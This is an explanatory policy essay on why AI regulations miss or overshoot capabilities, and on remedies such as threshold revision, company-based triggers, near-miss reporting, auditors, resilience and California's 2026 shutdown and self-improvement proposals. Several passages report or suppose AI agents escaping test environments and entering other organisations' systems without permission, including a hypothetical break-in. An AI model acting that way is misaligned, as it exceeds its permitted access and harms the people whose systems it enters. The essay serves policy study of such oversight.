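Delay explains why rules that once suited the technology, such as the 180-day rule on email, no longer do, but it can't explain gaps that existed from the start. When the first draft of the AI Act appeared in 2021, GPT-3 had been on the market for ten months and Replika for four years. People were using AI to put women's faces into pornography by 2017, but the draft only required disclosure of deepfakes. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent did not apply until 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

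Writing a law faster doesn't reliably help either. Ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, its reporting rule failed to cover the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act even benefited from passing slowly, because legislators had time to respond to ChatGPT.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with regulating a technology either early or late. While the technology is new, a government can still change its course but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

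The Collingridge dilemma predicts that early rules will often be wrong, but not whether they will cover too much or too little. People who don't know what a technology will do can overestimate it, as the scientists at Asilomar did with engineered bacteria, or underestimate it, as the Commission did with general-purpose models. The dilemma also predicts that either kind of mistake will be hard to correct later.

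A rival theory does predict which error regulators will make more often. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in UCLA Law Review, describes work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure leads authorities to make optimistic assumptions when fish stocks are uncertain, and so to permit too much fishing. If AI regulators behave the same way, they should miss real dangers more often than they guard against imaginary ones. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident fits this prediction, but the ban on subliminal techniques doesn't.

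The UCLA article also reviews four decades of experience and finds the dilemma less disabling than it sounds. Regulators have done well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as a factory process that emits a known pollutant. They have also done well with risks from scientific research, which is consistent with how quickly the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA. They struggle with technologies whose abilities are diffuse and poorly defined, which fairly describes general-purpose models.

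### Facts that a regulator can prove

To fine a company for breaking a rule, a regulator has to prove that the rule applied. Danger is hard to prove, so legislators choose a proxy that is easier to establish, such as key length, machine speed, the use of a plant pest or the number of training operations. If this explanation is right, a rule will work tolerably at first and then become less accurate as engineers change the relationship between the proxy and the danger. Companies will also aim just below any published number, as Nvidia did.

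Of the six explanations, measurement accounts for the most cases. It also explains why one rule can contain both kinds of mistake. The MTOPS limit, for example, covered a home computer but missed clusters.

Even a proxy can be hard to establish. SB 1047's $100 million cost test relied on average market prices for cloud computing. In August 2024 eight industry and policy groups objected in the letter *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (R Street Institute, 2024) that cloud customers negotiate their own prices and discounts, so working out an average would be "difficult to impossible". SB 53 has no such cost test.

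However, measurement problems explain how a rule goes wrong better than they explain why regulators chose its subject. The Commission could have put companion chatbots on its high-risk list without measuring their capabilities, since it is easy to see what they are sold for. The proposal for electronic persons didn't depend on measuring anything either.

### Rules that companies fight

The political explanation is that a rule about an ability AI systems lack costs companies little, so they save their lobbying for rules about products they already sell. Over time, laws would then become stricter about abilities that systems don't yet have than about those they do.

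Lobbying over the AI Act partly fits this. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission. In September 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It also asked them to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. The European Parliament's June 2023 version did not include it. OpenAI also argued that using AI to draft job descriptions or exam questions should not count as high-risk, and legislators later added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision. The company told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request.

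The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023. Industry and trade associations took part in 185 of them, and in 84 of the 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI. In position papers, Google and Microsoft asked governments to limit transparency duties to deepfakes or to images, audio and video, which would have exempted text from chatbots. In October 2023, Microsoft wrote that the EU's AI Act should cover only the most capable models "on the market and anticipated".

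The political explanation predicts that last request, but days later Google asked negotiators to reject the special class for the most capable models altogether. The numbers measure access, not influence, and Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying. France, Germany and Italy also opposed the rules, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The final Act kept the special class anyway. Lobbying continued after the Act passed. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covers a later Corporate Europe Observatory report that companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code for general-purpose models.

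SB 1047 is the hardest case for this explanation. In the explanation's simple version, companies should have ignored the bill, since opponents called its risks hypothetical. But Local News Matters reported that none of the dozens of Californian AI bills that year drew more disdain from large technology companies, founders and investors. More than 130 start-up founders and the investment firm Y Combinator warned that its vague wording could "kill California tech". Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), although Elon Musk supported it.

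A company can consider a danger imaginary and still fight the rule about it. In its letter, the coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". SB 1047's duties would have applied before any such harm had occurred. A rule about an ability that systems lack burdens companies little only if its duties don't apply until systems have that ability. Anthropic's implied promise to pause fits this revised claim, because the company dropped the promise when its models were getting closer to its thresholds, although it gave a different reason.

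Corporate Europe Observatory also claims that talk of existential risk helped companies by drawing attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts the public. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI catastrophe, headlines about present harms or benefits, or, in a control group, no headlines. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In one experiment, they slightly lowered people's ratings of how severe present harms would be, but the next experiment found no such effect. This is good evidence about public opinion, but a legislature has limited time, so members who worry about both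 dangers may still pass a bill on only one.

### Laws shaped by the last incident

Legislators often act after a scandal, when they know what went wrong. This should produce rules that closely match the last event but miss the next one. American law on dangerous microbes fits this pattern. Congress controlled transfers of listed organisms after a man ordered plague bacteria by mail, and controlled possession after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. Neither control covered an unlisted virus, such as the mousepox that Australian researchers made deadlier.

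Incidents also prompt corrections. California passed its companion chatbot law after a teenager's death, and the state reviewed SB 53 after the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images followed an outcry in January 2026 over sexualised pictures people made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. These examples suggest that incidents better explain when legislators notice a missed capability than why they missed it.

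Some rules came before any harm, so they can't be explained as reactions to it. Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant bacteria when the NIH wrote its guidelines, and no AI system had killed 50 people when California passed SB 53.

### Abilities that arrive in an unexpected order

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Someone who judges machines by human development would expect the opposite. If progress is this uneven, both the people who draft AI rules and experts are likely to overrate some abilities and underrate others.

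The British ministry's definition, for example, tied understanding intent to self-awareness, but AI agents have so far come close only to understanding intent. The coalition against SB 1047 made the opposite mistake in August 2024, when it quoted researchers as saying that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills". Nine weeks later Google announced that Big Sleep had discovered a software flaw. The discovery did not contradict the quoted statement, but it showed that such models could be dangerous without those abilities.

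Uneven progress has also dated Krafft and colleagues' own warning. In 2019 they reasonably called human-like abilities hypothetical, but three years later ChatGPT could hold a convincing conversation. California's companion chatbot law now sensibly includes "human-like" responses in its definition, because that likeness makes users attached.

This explanation is difficult to disprove, since anyone can attribute a surprise to uneven progress afterwards. A proper test would need forecasts that drafters wrote down before the systems appeared. Uneven progress also does little to explain why older laws failed when their technology developed steadily. For example, the number of keys a computer could try per second rose much as engineers expected, but the 40-bit limit still failed.

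### What a fair sample would need

Almost all the evidence for these explanations comes from case studies, and people wrote most of those because something had gone wrong. A rule that works without trouble for 20 years leaves far fewer documents than a lawsuit, veto or break-in. Documented successes, such as the "artificial voice" rule, are too few to show how often rules succeed.

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 rules in force relied on a proxy, and that 40 of the 50 rules that failed were among them. Then 5% of the rules with a proxy failed, and so did 5% of the rules without one. Someone who studied only the failures could not discover this, and might think that 40 out of 50 was strong evidence against proxies.

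The Collingridge dilemma itself had this weakness. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that Collingridge drew mainly on the troubles of the 1960s and 1970s and saw nuclear power as the clearest example. The article argues that civilian nuclear power has since had a remarkably good safety record despite Chernobyl, and that airlines have too. It credits layers of backup equipment and a small number of technically competent operators.

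A fairer study would list every AI provision that several legislatures adopted over a fixed period, along with the bills that failed. Researchers who didn't know how each provision later fared would use documents from the time to record what ability it assumed and what systems could then do. They would then check each provision after two years and five years, and count the successes. They would also need comparable rules on other technologies. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) offers a starting point because it aims to score large numbers of AI policy proposals, but a proposal's score doesn't measure how the law worked.

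Such a study would depend on difficult judgments. When two members of Krafft's team sorted the researchers' 18 definitions into four types, they initially agreed on only 56% of them, and deciding whether an ability existed on a given date may be even harder. The study would also take years, because the postponement means nobody could carry out a five-year check on most of the AI Act's high-risk duties before the end of 2032.

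## How can a rule be kept matched to the technology?

Early mistakes would matter less if governments could correct their rules quickly, or base them on facts that change more slowly than AI models do. Legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and some have been tried in other fields.

### Letting an agency change the number

A legislature can let an agency revise part of a law without passing a new one. Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold through a "delegated act". The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the article cites more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission can also add indicators other than compute.

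The threshold has not changed since legislators chose it, although it now covers far more models than they expected. American export officials used a similar power to raise their limit on computer speed three times in about a year, but manufacturers wanted those increases. When a safety threshold has become too high, fewer people usually press to lower it, since outsiders rarely know which models fall below it. Anthropic's request for a lower American threshold is an exception.

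California considered giving an official this kind of power. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The law Newsom signed provides only for yearly recommendations, which the Legislature can ignore.

An expiry date gives legislators a set time to reconsider a rule, which lapses unless they renew it. Congress put end dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and renewed them repeatedly, but in 2015 the approaching deadline helped opponents end the bulk collection of phone records. Expiry dates are riskier for rules that protect people. Federal security standards for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate did not pass an extension in time, though the House had approved it 409 to 1 days earlier.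 A company that wanted to end an AI safety law with an expiry date would only need to delay its renewal.

Frequent revision also does little for a rule that measures the wrong thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise this objection to compute thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law on the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and expect the list to change much more slowly than the models do.

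Some writers compare AI with finance and medicines. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. AI services resemble the bank's products, because the developer keeps changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. A model whose weights are public is closer to the drug, since its developer can no longer change the copies other people hold.

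A company-based trigger also avoids difficult questions about counting compute. Suppose a model above the threshold produces a better design, and the developer uses that design to train an equally capable model below the threshold. A compute rule would need to specify whether some of the first model's operations count towards the second. States might answer differently, and developers would have a reason to choose the answer that kept them below the threshold. Under a company-based rule, both models belong to a covered developer.

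The duties can also cover more than individual models. A company might have to disclose at regular intervals any dangerous abilities it has found, so nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. It might also have to guard against a saboteur on its staff or protect a secret training method.

Companies could try to evade the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that an attempt by one of a few famous firms would be obvious. Other facts about a company are easier to change. One version of a proposed California initiative, *AI Worker Protection*, covers only companies that have either their main frontier research site or at least 100 frontier AI staff in the state, among other conditions, so a developer might escape it by moving people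 elsewhere.

The objection about small firms is harder to answer. A company could train many models like Magic's, which cost about $4 million, without spending $1 billion. Companies that train nothing can also have accidents with other people's models. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists Frontier Security, which was using a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among organisations that have reported possible rogue behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to that. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, since new dangers are likely to appear there first.

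### Reporting near misses

A law can also apply when a particular event occurs, whatever the model's size or the developer's budget. The event could be an injury or a near miss, such as an agent entering a computer without permission. This kind of law can't target an ability that no system has, because it applies only after a system has done the thing.

Aviation has the longest record of incident reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after an ambiguous instruction led its crew to descend too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and removed the names from them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation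 if the pilot reports it within ten days.

AI companies may have had a similar problem in 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli start-up, which may have left a testing environment connected to the internet by mistake. If it did, the first company to notice could have warned the other two by reporting it promptly.

If the definition of an incident covers every wrong click by an agent, officials will receive more reports than they can read. If a report leads straight to fines or heavier duties, developers have a reason not to look for incidents, which is why NASA's promise of confidentiality matters. Someone also has to act on the reports. The Oman Observer opinion piece *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes a weekly federal council where AI companies and intelligence officials would examine incidents and near misses,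 including those involving open models.

Near-miss reporting works best for dangers that give some warning. It would do little about an ability whose first misuse caused an epidemic.

### Outside verifiers

In 2026 Newsom signed two laws that move technical detail out of the statute and into standards that a commission can update. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 provides for the standards they apply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the second bill as it stood in July, before final amendments. In that version, a commission would write minimum standards for checking that a system obeys Californian law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond what the law requires. Auditors expert enough to apply the advanced standards could become "independent verification organisations". The commission would have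 to review its standards at least once a year.

Supporters say the state would set the results it wants, such as safety and accuracy, and leave experts to judge whether a system achieves them. This approach needs no compute threshold, so better algorithms wouldn't make it out of date. But the July text was voluntary in that failing to meet a standard would not by itself have made a company liable. Earlier versions of SB 53 and the companion chatbot law required audits, but legislators removed those clauses. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit of large frontier developers, but the audit mainly checks whether a company has complied with the law and its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

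There is little evidence yet on how well AI verification works. Trade associations that opposed AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", and the California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven commissioners then planned could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The advanced standards would also require judging whether a system's risk is appropriate for its foreseeable uses and misuses. Nobody can yet reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so the law could end up relying on auditors for something they can't do, just as many human oversight policies rely on people for oversight they can't provide.

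Auditors also have difficulty staying independent, because developers usually choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Factories there used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment is good evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who chooses and pays them, although it changed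 several things at once and pollution is easier to measure than a model's abilities.

The federal government is considering a different body, a self-regulatory organisation that every frontier developer would have to join. According to Lawfare, its rules would have the force of law, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to the courts. Critics fear that the industry would control the organisation or that its rules would be stifling.

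### Strengthening what AI might attack

A government can avoid the problem of defining AI by protecting whatever AI might damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes this approach as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. It groups the measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. To protect against hacking, for example, an organisation could keep sensitive records off the internet, fix security flaws quickly and store backups.

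In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what rules for a few developers can achieve. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that the spread of dangerous abilities would justify a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

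Much of this spending is useful even if the feared ability never arrives. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which would also help against an ordinary epidemic. The foundation also plans to help protect organisations that can't afford the computer defences of large companies. According to Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026), the foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience.

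Governments have been less willing to pay for resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. One likely reason is that voters rarely notice failed attacks. Repairs also take a long time to reach everyone, as the old export modes in encryption software showed. A resilience programme has to reach thousands of organisations, because an attacker needs only one that is weak.

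### California's November 2026 review

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom's order of 18 September asked for recommendations by 16 November. These were to include a way to shut down dangerous models, which had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The four outside experts who advised on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

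| Recommendation | What it addresses | Present or expected in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| State baseline standards and independent testing for all AI developers | Companies that set and check their own standards | Present |
| Wider incident reporting, with critical incidents due in 48 hours | Agents that escape tests and enter other systems | Present |
| Proof that developers can shut models down, and a state power to order it | Escaped agents, and companies that refuse to stop them | Partly present |
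| Disclosure of the computing used to automate AI development | AI that does part of the research | Present |
| Power to cap recursive self-improvement | AI that designs its own successor without human input | Expected |

SB 53 already shortens its 15-day deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Under further proposals listed by Lost Coast Outpost, the state would license verifiers and consider assigning them to companies itself, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. It would also protect contractors and former employees who report dangers.

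Two of the recommendations could repeat older mistakes. A developer can stop a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If the law required proof of complete shutdown for open models, no developer could comply.

The cap depends on how legislators define recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California describes it as a model designing its successor "without human input". If that definition is taken literally, a company could stay outside it by having one employee approve each step, however little the employee understood. A looser definition might cover the coding assistants that most developers already use.

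The evidence on how close AI is to this ability varies with the kind of work. Kapoor and colleagues report that AI has improved rapidly at research tasks whose results are easy to check. But when they tested agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

Supporters give several reasons for acting before the ability is complete. The state argues that AI that builds more AI could leave people unable to see or control how the technology develops, and by then a regulator might not be able to gather the evidence for a rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that a sudden leap in abilities could leave too little time to reduce the risk. *Radical Optionality* recommends building the government's capacity early because nobody knows which abilities will arrive. That uncertainty is a better reason to train inspectors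 and collect data than to set a particular limit.

Disclosure of the computing used for automated research is the easiest of these proposals to justify, because it would cost little and help show when a cap was needed. A power to impose a cap would burden nobody until the state used it, but officials would need a clear test for when to do so.

Most of the reactions in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) come from people who favour stricter rules. Reich complained that a developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the guidance on emergency shutdowns. The baseline standards will probably meet more resistance because they would apply to "all AI companies". Unless the standards vary with risk, a two-person firm that sells a spam filter would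 need independent testing, as OpenAI would.

The review took only two months, but in early December none of its recommendations had become law.

### One break-in under each design

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $100 million at Magic's rate. During a test, the model enters another company's database and copies some files, but injures nobody. SB 53 requires no report, because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The table shows what would happen under each design if the developer spent $3 billion a year on research, and if it spent $200 million.

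| Design | Large developer | Small developer | Burden on harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 | Covered, but the break-in is probably not reportable | Same | Falls on every model above the new line |
| Company spending above $1 billion | Covered | Not covered | Falls on all the large company's models and none of the small one's |
| Near-miss reporting for any model | Must report | Must report | Slight until something happens |
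| Mandatory verification for all developers | Checked before the break-in | Checked before the break-in | Falls on every developer |
| Resilience | May prevent the break-in | May prevent the break-in | None, but the public and potential victims pay |

Lowering the threshold would not be enough to cover this break-in, because SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident would still exclude it. If legislators added unauthorised access to the definition but kept the threshold, the law would still not cover it. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models one at a time would help only if it already knew that a particular model was dangerous.

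A spending test would cover the large developer without making it count operations. The duties attached to the test would determine whether that developer had to report the break-in. The small developer would have no duties, even though its model did the same thing.

Verification is the only legal duty in the table that might have prevented the break-in, and only if an auditor had found the hole in the test environment. It would also cost harmless developers the most. California could reduce that cost by requiring full audits only for agents that can run commands or reach the internet, though legislators would then have to define those abilities and keep the definition current.

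Near-miss reporting covers both developers and burdens everyone else least, but it works only if somebody notices the break-in and knows whose model was responsible. That isn't guaranteed. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days before OpenAI said that its agents had carried it out. A small developer with less monitoring might never learn that its agents had broken in, so a reporting law would capture more of these break-ins if it also applied to the companies whose systems the agents enter.
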